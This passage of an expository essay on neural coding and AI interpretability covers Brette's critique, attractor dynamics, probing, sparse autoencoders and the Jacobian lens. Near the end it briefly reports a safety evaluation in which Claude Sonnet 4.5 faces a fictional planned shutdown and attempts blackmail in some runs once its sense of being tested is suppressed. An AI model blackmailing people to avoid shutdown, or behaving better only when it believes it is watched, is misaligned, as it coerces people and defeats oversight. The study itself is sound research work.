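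Brette gives the heart as an example. Its cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so their firing rate corresponds to running speed, but hardly anyone would call it a code for running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, replied that treating it as one would not be a "reasonable coding analysis" because it does not identify the right variables. Brette answers that they need to explain what makes a coding analysis reasonable.

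The heart example counts most against the view that decoding is enough. Anyone who also requires readout can exclude the heart unless some later stage uses its rate as information about speed. Pohl and colleagues, who defend neural representations, accept part of the complaint. They write that many decoding models are only tools for estimating information, not models of the neural code.

### Correspondences that change with context

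Brette also argues that a correspondence measured in one experiment depends on conditions that can't be determined from that activity. The visual neuron described earlier fires 20 spikes per second at its preferred orientation and 8 at 30° away. If lower-contrast stripes reduce its response above baseline to 37% of the usual size, it also fires 8 at its preferred orientation. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart because she set the contrast, but an animal has to do so from its own neural activity.

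A population can solve this particular problem, because if contrast scales every neuron's response equally, the ratios between responses still indicate the tilt. In reply to a similar proposal, Brette argues that a vector is "no more structured than a scalar", so using populations doesn't explain how activity comes to mean anything to the animal. He may be right about meaning, but his point doesn't show that the argument from context holds for populations. Researchers can find out whether a population response identifies the stimulus across contexts by training a decoder in one context and testing it in another.

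Adaptation is a change of context that is harder to handle. Many sensory neurons fire less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers often describe this as a way to transmit more information. Brette points out that this works only if the receiver has information about how the relation between stimulus and firing has changed, and the brain has no separate access to the stimulus to work this out. To call the adapted activity a code that the animal uses, a researcher would have to show that later stages of processing compensate for the change.

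Brette's most detailed case concerns hearing. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found neurons in the lateral superior olive, a structure in the brainstem, whose firing rates varied steadily with this difference, and for decades they held that these neurons encoded it by subtraction. In 2018, Franken and colleagues reported that experimenters had mostly recorded the wrong cells. The neurons that send signals on to other areas fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side, so earlier researchers had missed them. Brette blames the coding metaphor for making the earlier account so convincing. But a researcher who required that other neurons read the code would have asked which cells project to the next stage, so the case supports a stricter definition of a code at least as well as it supports abandoning codes.

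### Whether a code needs someone to read it

A written code is useful only to someone who knows what its symbols stand for. Brette argues that if neural activity were a code in this sense, the brain would need an interpreter that already knew about both the activity and the world. Explaining how the interpreter knows would require another interpreter inside it, and so on without end. In his view, it doesn't help to ask what the brain can decode instead of what the experimenter can, because the brain doesn't turn its activity back into stimulus values.

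Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that an explanation needing such an interpreter would fail, but thinks Brette is "preaching to the converted", since Turing's theory of computation already showed how to do without one. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, describe how researchers can end the regress by breaking a psychological ability into simpler and simpler functions until those that remain involve no psychology. Encoding and decoding suit this procedure because they can be defined purely by probabilities.

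This answer works for readout, since a neuron can fire when the sum of its inputs exceeds 10 without any knowledge of what those inputs stand for. But "reading" then means little more than being affected in a particular way, which is close to how Brette thinks neuroscientists should describe neurons. The remaining dispute is whether calling such effects a code adds anything.

### Causes in a system with loops

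Researchers who describe the brain in terms of coding usually picture a sequence in which a stimulus produces activity, later areas decode it, and behaviour follows. Brette objects that causes run in loops, because neurons affect one another in both directions and an animal's movements change what it senses next. He also objects to treating a spike count as a cause, because experimenters compute the count over a period they choose, while each spike has its effect at a particular moment. He concludes that functions belong to the whole organism, not to its parts.

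Barack and Jaegle reply that biologists routinely assign functions to parts. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goals these functions serve belong to the whole organism. Barack and Jaegle also argue that a system can be circular overall while pairs of its elements have one-way relations, and that engineers successfully approximate continuous, looping systems by calculating one small step after another. They call it a category mistake to infer that the brain must have a linear structure because the concept of coding has one.

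Brette answers with the example of three gears, each meshing with the other two. Any two would turn, but all three together can't, because meshed gears must turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise, the second and third must both turn anticlockwise, which they can't do because they mesh with each other. Studying one pair at a time would never reveal this. He adds that coding claims relate a neuron to something outside the brain, not to another neuron.

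He uses another example to criticize perturbation. An office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and anyone who starts coming earlier will find one too, so both observation and intervention support the conclusion that arriving early causes people to find a space. The boss concludes that the problem would disappear if everyone came earlier, but two people would still have nowhere to park.

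The boss's mistake is to extend a result about one employee to all of them together. Arrival time does affect whether a particular employee finds a space, just as current applied to the motion area MT biases a monkey's choices. The example shows that such results don't explain the whole system, but it gives no reason to reject them. Brette accepts that components have roles. His disagreement with Barack and Jaegle is therefore narrower than his article suggested, and concerns whether studying parts in terms of codes will lead to an understanding of how they work together.

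### What building AI required

*Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019) supports Brette with an argument based on how AI is built. Santoro, Hill and colleagues worked at DeepMind, the AI company that built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's designers specified its goal, how it interacted with the game, how it planned and how it learned, without relying on theories of neural coding. Santoro and colleagues also argue that a theory of responses to given stimuli isn't enough to design an intelligent agent, because the agent's own decisions determine what it observes next.

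They don't conclude that trained networks lack codes. They mention networks that learned to navigate and developed units resembling grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Nobody designed those units to encode position, but researchers could identify the pattern after training. The history of AI is therefore good evidence that engineers can build a capable system without a theory of codes, but much weaker evidence about how to explain a system that already exists. Engineers can choose a learning rule and train the system, whereas neuroscientists have to work out what evolution and experience have produced.

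### Representations without encodings

Some commentators took Brette to be rejecting representations altogether, which he denies. A cat can direct its eyes to the source of a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. The sound is over before the eyes move, so the cat can't be steering by continuous feedback from it. Its behaviour depends on the location of the source, which its ears no longer provide. Brette accepts this as representation in an "as if" sense, meaning that the animal behaves as if it had a record of the location. He doesn't think it follows that some group of neurons holds an encoding of the location for other neurons to read. He also accepts that coding is a reasonable description of how receptors turn light into electrical signals, and perhaps of the optic nerve, where signals flow mostly one way through a bottleneck.

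For the rest, he proposes describing processes. In the stretch reflex, a sensory neuron fires when a muscle lengthens and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Let $x$ be how far the muscle has stretched, $u$ the pull of a load and $k$ the strength of the reflex. A much simplified description is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - kx$$

Under a steady load, the muscle settles at $x = u/k$ and returns there after a disturbance. This explains what the reflex achieves without referring to what the sensory neuron encodes. However, the equation contains the term $-kx$ only because the neuron's firing varies with stretch and the motor neuron responds to that firing. The explanation therefore still relies on a correspondence and on a later stage that uses it, even though it doesn't mention a code.

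Brette concedes that the process-based view raises more questions than it answers, but says that the coding metaphor hides those questions.

### Activity as a dynamical system

The idea of describing the brain by its own dynamics is older than this debate. *Letting the Brain Speak for itself* (2011) describes a line of thought in which stimuli perturb activity that the brain is already generating, instead of writing a description of the world into it. The general equation is

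$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the population response, called the state in this approach. The input from outside the population is $u$, and $f$ is the rule for how the state changes, set largely by the connections between neurons. The path of the state over time is a trajectory. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby trajectories return. It may be a single point, as in the reflex, or a line. On a line attractor, the state returns to the line if pushed off it but stays wherever it is along the line, so the network can hold a value after the input has gone.

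In 2012, Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues used this approach to address a difficulty in the motor cortex. Georgopoulos and his group had treated neurons there as encoding the direction of a reach, but many neurons have complicated responses that rise and fall several times during one movement, and their preferred directions can change along the way. Churchland's team recorded from monkeys making many different reaches and looked for planes in the population space where the state followed

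$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This rule makes the state rotate at a fixed speed $\omega$. In the first fifth of a second or so of movement, the states for different reaches rotated in the same direction, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement. The reaches differed in where the rotation began and how large it was, both of which depended on the state the monkey's brain had arrived at while preparing to move. Simulated neurons that simply encoded the hand's velocity did not produce the same pattern.

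A single rule for many reaches explains responses that look disorderly when neurons are examined one at a time. But rotation is weaker evidence for dynamics inside the motor cortex than it first seemed. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that the analysis finds rotations whenever neurons become active in a consistent sequence. In 2021, Hari Kalidindi and colleagues found similar rotations in the touch areas of the cortex, and in model networks that received feedback from the limb but had no recurrent connections (loops through which units affect one another). The input $u$ can therefore produce rotations that a researcher might attribute to $f$.

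### Choosing which evidence to use

Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues showed in 2013 how dynamics could explain a flexible decision. Monkeys saw dots that moved left or right and were mostly red or mostly green. A cue indicated whether to report the motion or the colour. The researchers found information about both features in the prefrontal cortex whichever feature the monkeys had to report, so the brain was not blocking the irrelevant one before it reached that area.

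They then trained an artificial network with recurrent connections to do the task, and examined how it worked. In each context, the network accumulated evidence along an approximate line attractor. Both features pushed the state off the line, but only the relevant one left it at a new position once the state had returned. A system with two numbers is enough to reproduce the effect:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = k x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2$$

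The choice depends on $x_1$, the position along the line, while $x_2$ fades. Suppose a burst of rightward motion adds (1, 1) to the state and a burst of red adds (1, −1). The cue sets $k$ to 1 for motion and −1 for colour. As $x_2$ fades, it adds $k$ times the starting value of $x_2$ to $x_1$. In the motion context, the motion burst leaves $x_1$ at 2 and the red burst leaves it at 0. In the colour context, the results are reversed.

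Immediately after the bursts, a linear decoder can recover both features in either context. It can't be used to predict which one will affect the choice, because that depends on $k$, which is part of the rule rather than the state. Here the dynamical description, unlike decoding, explains how the network reads out one feature and not the other.

The evidence that monkeys use this mechanism is indirect. The researchers recorded most of the neurons at different times, so they had to assemble the trajectories from averages, and they did not perturb the activity. Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues have since shown that networks can select the relevant evidence in several ways. Rats doing a similar task with sounds seemed to use different mixtures of these mechanisms, even when they performed equally well.

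### Pushing the state along a line

Recordings alone can't establish that a neural population has a line attractor. If its activity moves slowly along a line, the population may be sustaining that activity itself, or it may be following a slowly changing input. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by briefly perturbing the activity and observing what it does afterward.

In 2024, Amit Vinograd, David Anderson and colleagues perturbed neural activity in the hypothalamus of male mice. The same group had found earlier that, as a male became more aggressive towards an intruder, activity there moved along an approximate line and stayed raised between attacks. They now found the same kind of activity in mice whose heads were held still while they watched other mice fight. Keeping the head still let the researchers use holographic optogenetics, which activates chosen neurons with light.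 They fitted a dynamical model to the recordings, identified the neurons that contributed most to movement along the line, and activated a few of them.

Repeated pulses of light moved the state further along the line, and it stayed near its new position after each pulse. When the experimenters activated neurons that pushed the state away from the line, it quickly returned. The neurons that contributed to the line influenced one another more strongly than they influenced other cells, and the line was more stable in mice where these connections were stronger. These results are much better evidence that the population maintains its own state than a recorded trajectory could be. They don't show that moving the state makes a mouse more aggressive, because the mice had their heads fixed and couldn't attack.

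### Whether an attractor is a kind of code

Vinograd and colleagues titled their paper *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions. The mathematics supports them in the simplest case. If the position $z$ along a line attractor changes only with its input, then

$$z(T) = z(0) + \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

The position corresponds to the total input so far, and a decoder could recover that total from it. If later stages act on the position, it is also a code under the readout view. The attractor explains how the network maintains the position, whereas calling the position a code is a claim about what it corresponds to and what uses it.

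Combining the two can produce predictions that neither produces alone. Noise should make the position drift along the line, because nothing pulls it back in that direction. An animal that relies on the stored value should then make matching errors. Klaus Wimmer, Albert Compte and colleagues found this in 2014 in monkeys that had to remember the location of a spot for a few seconds. Small shifts in prefrontal activity during the delay predicted whether the monkey later looked slightly clockwise or anticlockwise of the true location.

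The descriptions can be tested against each other where they predict different activity. In the motor cortex, a model in which neurons encode only hand velocity predicts responses that follow velocity, whereas a rotating system predicts that the current state determines the next one in the same way for every reach. Churchland's data fit the second prediction better. The muscles still need suitable commands, and his team showed that sums of rotating signals could reproduce muscle activity. Their result rules out a simple velocity code but leaves other codes for movement possible. Brette's critique is most persuasive against treating neural activity as a set of labels to be read, and the experiments on attractors are compatible with codes that a network actively maintains.

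### What calling it a representation explains

The philosopher William Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer raise a doubt that applies even when activity passes every test in the framework of Pohl and colleagues. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, the two think that researchers overstate what representations explain and predict, because a "causal mediator" would do equally well. For example, if moving dots cause activity in MT and this activity influences a monkey's choice, those causal links are enough to predict what recording or stimulating MT will show. Adding that the activity represents motion doesn't change the prediction. Ramsey and Krakauer would set a higher standard of evidence for representation, which might depend on how higher-level computations use the activity.

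One reply is that representations, unlike mere causes, can be wrong. When a monkey's stored value for the location of a spot drifts, it makes sense to say that its brain misrepresented the location. But one can also describe the drift, and the error it causes, without calling it misrepresentation. Kenneth Aizawa offers a different defence, arguing that scientists may posit unseen states because these best explain behaviour, without first finding activity that varies with a stimulus. This reasoning could well apply to the cat that looks towards a click after the sound has ended. Brette would accept the inference to a representation in the "as if" sense, but not any further inference about which neurons encode the location.

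Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think it is too early to settle on one definition of representation. Scientists use the concept to try to explain abilities such as perception and memory, and they don't yet know whether a successful explanation will refer to single neurons, to dynamics or to something else. Their example is pressing on a closed eye, which makes people see spots of light because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light seems relevant to vision. A definition based on responses alone would not exclude pressure, and in less familiar parts of the brain nobody yet knows which responses are relevant.

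A reader of their summary objected that scientists won't recognise success if their goal remains unspecified, and that no number of correlations can settle what neural activity is about. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't defend every use of the word, and they accept that some ambiguity is harmful and avoidable. Their argument is most convincing for the general concept. It is a weaker defence of vagueness about a particular experiment, because researchers can already state whether they decoded a feature, showed that the animal used it, or changed behaviour by inducing it.

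## Decoding the internal activity of artificial networks

Most of the practical obstacles to studying neural codes in brains are absent in artificial networks. A researcher can record every unit, so no unrecorded population can be driving both the recorded activity and the output. The researcher can also get more data just by running the network on more text or images.

The lack of noise across repeats also changes what successful decoding shows. The covariance $\Sigma$ that limits the best linear decoder in a brain is zero in a network, so a decoder can in principle separate any two inputs whose activations differ at all. If every text in a collection produces a different activation $r$, then $r$ determines which text it was, and therefore every feature $s$ of that text:

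$$H(s \mid r) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(s;r) = H(s)$$

The layer then carries complete information about the text's topic, its grammar and even whether it has a prime number of letters. Some decoder could extract each of these properties, so the existence of a decoder means very little. The puzzle about faces and the retina comes up in every layer of every network.

Decoding is useful when it tests what a simple decoder can recover from inputs that also differ in many other ways. For example, a decoder for whether a film review is favourable has to work whichever film the review is about.

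### Linear probes and control tasks

The most common simple decoder is the linear probe. A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, saves the activations from one layer and trains a linear decoder to predict the labels from them, leaving the network unchanged. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a probe on each layer of several networks that classify images. The probes became steadily more accurate from first layer to last. Later layers can't contain more information about an object than the pixels do, so the improvement came from a change in the format of the information, like the change between the retina and the inferior temporal cortex.

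*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains why the decoder has to be simple. If it is complex, its success shows only that the input contained the information and that the network did not destroy it. The paper also proposes testing the same kind of decoder on the input. If it works there, the network didn't have to learn anything for the decoder to succeed. For instance, counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, including geography, so a linear decoder that recovers the locations of cities from a language model may be picking up a pattern that was already in the text.

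Even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. Testing on held-out data exposes most of this memorisation, as it does in neuroscience, but can miss some of it in language because the same words appear in both the training and held-out sentences. A probe that learns one answer per word can therefore do well on new sentences even if the network has computed nothing about their grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in 2019. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. Hewitt and Liang then defined

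$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe identifies the part of speech of 96% of held-out words and the random label of 70%, for a selectivity of 26 percentage points. A probe with an extra hidden layer might score 97% and 93%, for a selectivity of 4 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it is much weaker evidence about the network, because it could have done almost as well by learning an answer for each word.

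Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with hidden layers had low selectivity on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but those on the second were much more selective. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on whether the probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity.

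Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that a researcher who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They accepted that, as a result, a network's activations never contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Their argument is sound if the aim is to measure information, but then probing can't reveal what the network has done with its input. Selectivity is more useful for learning what the network has done, but it doesn't show that later layers use the information a probe recovers, and with some accurate probes they don't.

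### A network that plays Othello

Othello is a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, trained a small transformer on the move lists of millions of games. The network received only the names of the squares the players chose, with no board and no rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

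The researchers then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty after each move. Linear probes were wrong on at least about a fifth of the squares, not much better than probes trained on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on less than 2%. The network seemed to store the board in a format that no weighted sum could recover.

In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the problem was the labels. When they labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent, linear probes on the later layers classified about 99% of the squares correctly.

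A little algebra shows why the choice mattered so much. For one occupied square, let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $p$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then

$$m = c\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = m\,p$$

If the network stores $m$ and $p$, recovering the colour means multiplying them, which a linear decoder can't do. The colour is black when $m$ and $p$ are equal and white when they differ, and a weighted sum with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations of $m$ and $p$ right. A hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why the more complex probes succeeded. Much of the linear probes' accuracy probably came from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

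Describing the board as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of whoever moves next, also suits the network's task. The rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, so the network can use the same computation on every turn.

The first team had already shown that the network used its representation of the board. They adjusted its activations until their probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The edits worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the network could not have memorised. Nanda's team later got similar results by simply adding a vector along the "mine or theirs" direction. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven other language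 models on Othello, some of them much larger, and found that these had also learned the layout of the board.

The first linear probes failed as much because of the labels the researchers chose as because of how the network represented the board. Neuroscientists run the same risk. If neurons encode an object's position relative to the animal's body, a linear decoder for the object's position in the room may fail whenever the animal turns around. In Othello, researchers had only a few plausible ways to describe the board, and a more powerful probe had already shown that the network's activity contained the board state. For a network trained on most of the internet, researchers often have no such list of candidate descriptions.

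### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get the variables from the activations themselves. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

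$$h = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The vector $h$ has more entries than $x$, often many times more. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, whose first term penalises differences between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. The training uses no labels, so researchers name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

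The second term has a cost. Take an activation that consists of a single concept with strength $a$, and suppose that the autoencoder has learned its direction exactly, with length 1. The loss is $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest at

$$h = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder records a concept of strength 1 as 0.8, and misses a concept of strength 0.2 altogether. A linear probe trained on labelled examples has no such threshold. Newer designs reduce the distortion, but any limit on the number of active features leaves something out. Cirillo and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the learned set will contain the concept a researcher is looking for, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different sets.

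In 2025, several teams compared autoencoder features with plain probes, and the features mostly did worse. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used 113 classification datasets and conditions in which the features might help, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data, whereas probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new kinds. In AxBench, a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, the difference between the average activation with a concept and the average without it was a better detector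 of the concept than the autoencoder's features.

These tests all began with a concept that someone had already named and labelled, which gives probes an advantage. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought of. That fits the Othello case, where the hard part was thinking of the concept "mine or theirs". If they are right, these tests are poor measures of what sparse autoencoders do best.

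### Building a decoder from downstream effects

The Jacobian lens needs neither labels nor a learned set of features. Its weights come from the effect an activation has on what the model later outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the lens at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

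A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, the researchers calculate how a tiny change would alter the final layer's vector at that position and at every later one. They then average over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

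$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer. To decode an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and pass the result through the output matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

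Here "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting these numbers gives a list of the words that, on average across contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to output now or later.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. A token's score is roughly the dot product of that vector with the activation. A linear probe computes its score the same way, but its weights are fitted to data, so it may use a unit only to cancel noise. The Jacobian lens derives its weights from each unit's effect on later output, so a unit with no effect gets no weight.

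Averaging over many passages keeps the effects that a direction has in most contexts and cancels those it has in only a few, but it also removes much else. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this loss in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Across 39 layers, the averaged matrix predicted the model's top output token only 2% of the time. But for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it carried the concept Italy, which the prompt never names.

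Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with two older lenses. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a matrix and an offset for each layer to predict the model's final output. They tested all three on six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concept most reliably on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On a prompt that led to the answer "red" by way of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 40% of the way through the model.

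The tuned lens was also the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. Nanda explains this reversal in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. The tuned lens is trained to predict, so it learns what usually follows from an activation, including conclusions that the model hasn't computed yet. The Jacobian lens measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off most of those later computations.

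As a simplified example, suppose that an activation contains the concept France with a strength $h$ of either 0 or 2, and that later layers compute Paris from it through a steep sigmoid, $f(h) = 1/(1+e^{-10(h-1)})$. Since $f$ is close to 0 at $h=0$ and close to 1 at $h=2$, a regression over the data gives a slope of 0.5 and would decode Paris whenever France is present. But the slope of $f$ itself is only about 0.0005 at both values, so the Jacobian hardly links France to Paris. The Jacobian still links the concept to the word "France", provided that the later layers pass that signal on roughly in proportion to $h$.

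The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is less certain outside Anthropic's models. A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), applies both lenses to the small open model Gemma 3 4B, using only one prompt, about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the lenses on 125 cases in another open model, Minerva-7B, looking for prompts where the model seemed to suppress something it could have output. The Jacobian lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21. The lenses differed on four cases, all in the Jacobian lens's favor, but chance alone would produce a split this one-sided one time in eight.

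### Swapping one concept for another

A J-lens vector reflects average effects, so it can't show by itself that the model uses a concept on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging concepts. To swap concept $s$ for concept $t$, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, calculate how much of each the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and write the result back:

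$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, needed because the two vectors are not perpendicular, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, the swap would turn an activation with 3 units of spider, 0.5 of ant and 7 of something else into one with 0.5 of spider, 3 of ant and the same 7 of something else.

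Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 6 after the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its internal activity. In another test, the first line of a couplet ended in "night", and the model ended the second with "coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at every position, the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" showed that the planned rhyme had been influencing the word before it.

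Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap changed the top answer to the matching one 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had the answer, and that the vector for spider did not work simply because it overlapped with the vector for 8. Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so overlap could still explain the results for those prompts.

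It is harder to make the same swap work across tasks. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if later layers all use the same vector for a country. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the matching answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The failures mostly occurred when the original concept's vector had been only weakly active, so the model may represent small numbers along some other direction.

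### What the lens leaves out of an activation

The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. Despite its name, it is not a separate part of the model or even a linear subspace, since the full set of vectors usually spans every dimension. The J-space is selective because each sum uses only a few vectors. The best such sum accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of a typical activation.

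To test whether that small part matters more than the rest, the researchers built a plain probe direction for each intermediate concept, without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. They repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

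| What the researchers swapped | Trials on which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of the probe direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer, and much of the effect it did have passed through the J-space later on. For questions that asked the model to name what it was "thinking of", a similar split gave 59% against 5%. That result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The results on intermediate concepts are stronger evidence, because the model never outputs the words for those concepts.

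Even a decoder built from the model's own downstream effects can recover a concept that has no influence on the task at hand. The clearest demonstration used passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the researchers asked the model to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway. Swapping the model's internal representation of Spanish for that of French changed the first two answers, with Gabriel García Márquez becoming Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

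A model can also use information that the lens doesn't detect. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have used the length of the earlier ones. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count was available in both cases, but unless the task required naming it or calculating with it, it was not in a form that the lens could detect.

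### Suppressing concepts

The team also removed J-space content in bulk by deleting the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse at analogies, translation and summaries, scoring well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5. But it did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, and at most positions in ordinary text its next-token predictions changed much less than its answers to the multi-step questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, as one would expect if the J-space holds intermediate results that the model can instead write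 down.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this pattern to the "global workspace" in some theories of consciousness. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess this comparison in invited commentaries.

Removing the vectors for particular words can change a model's behaviour. In a fictional scenario that safety researchers use, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it described the situation as a test in its written reasoning. After the researchers removed the vectors for about 30 words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The concept of a test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but a minor one, since the model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs. The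 runs came from only six versions of the scenario.

### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens can name only concepts that match a single token. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions to a model in a text it processes, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a harder case, in which the token "photo" might stand for photographs or for photoperiodism, the response of plants to day length. The output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with no indication of how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can make no sense of some lists and have not worked out how often this happens.

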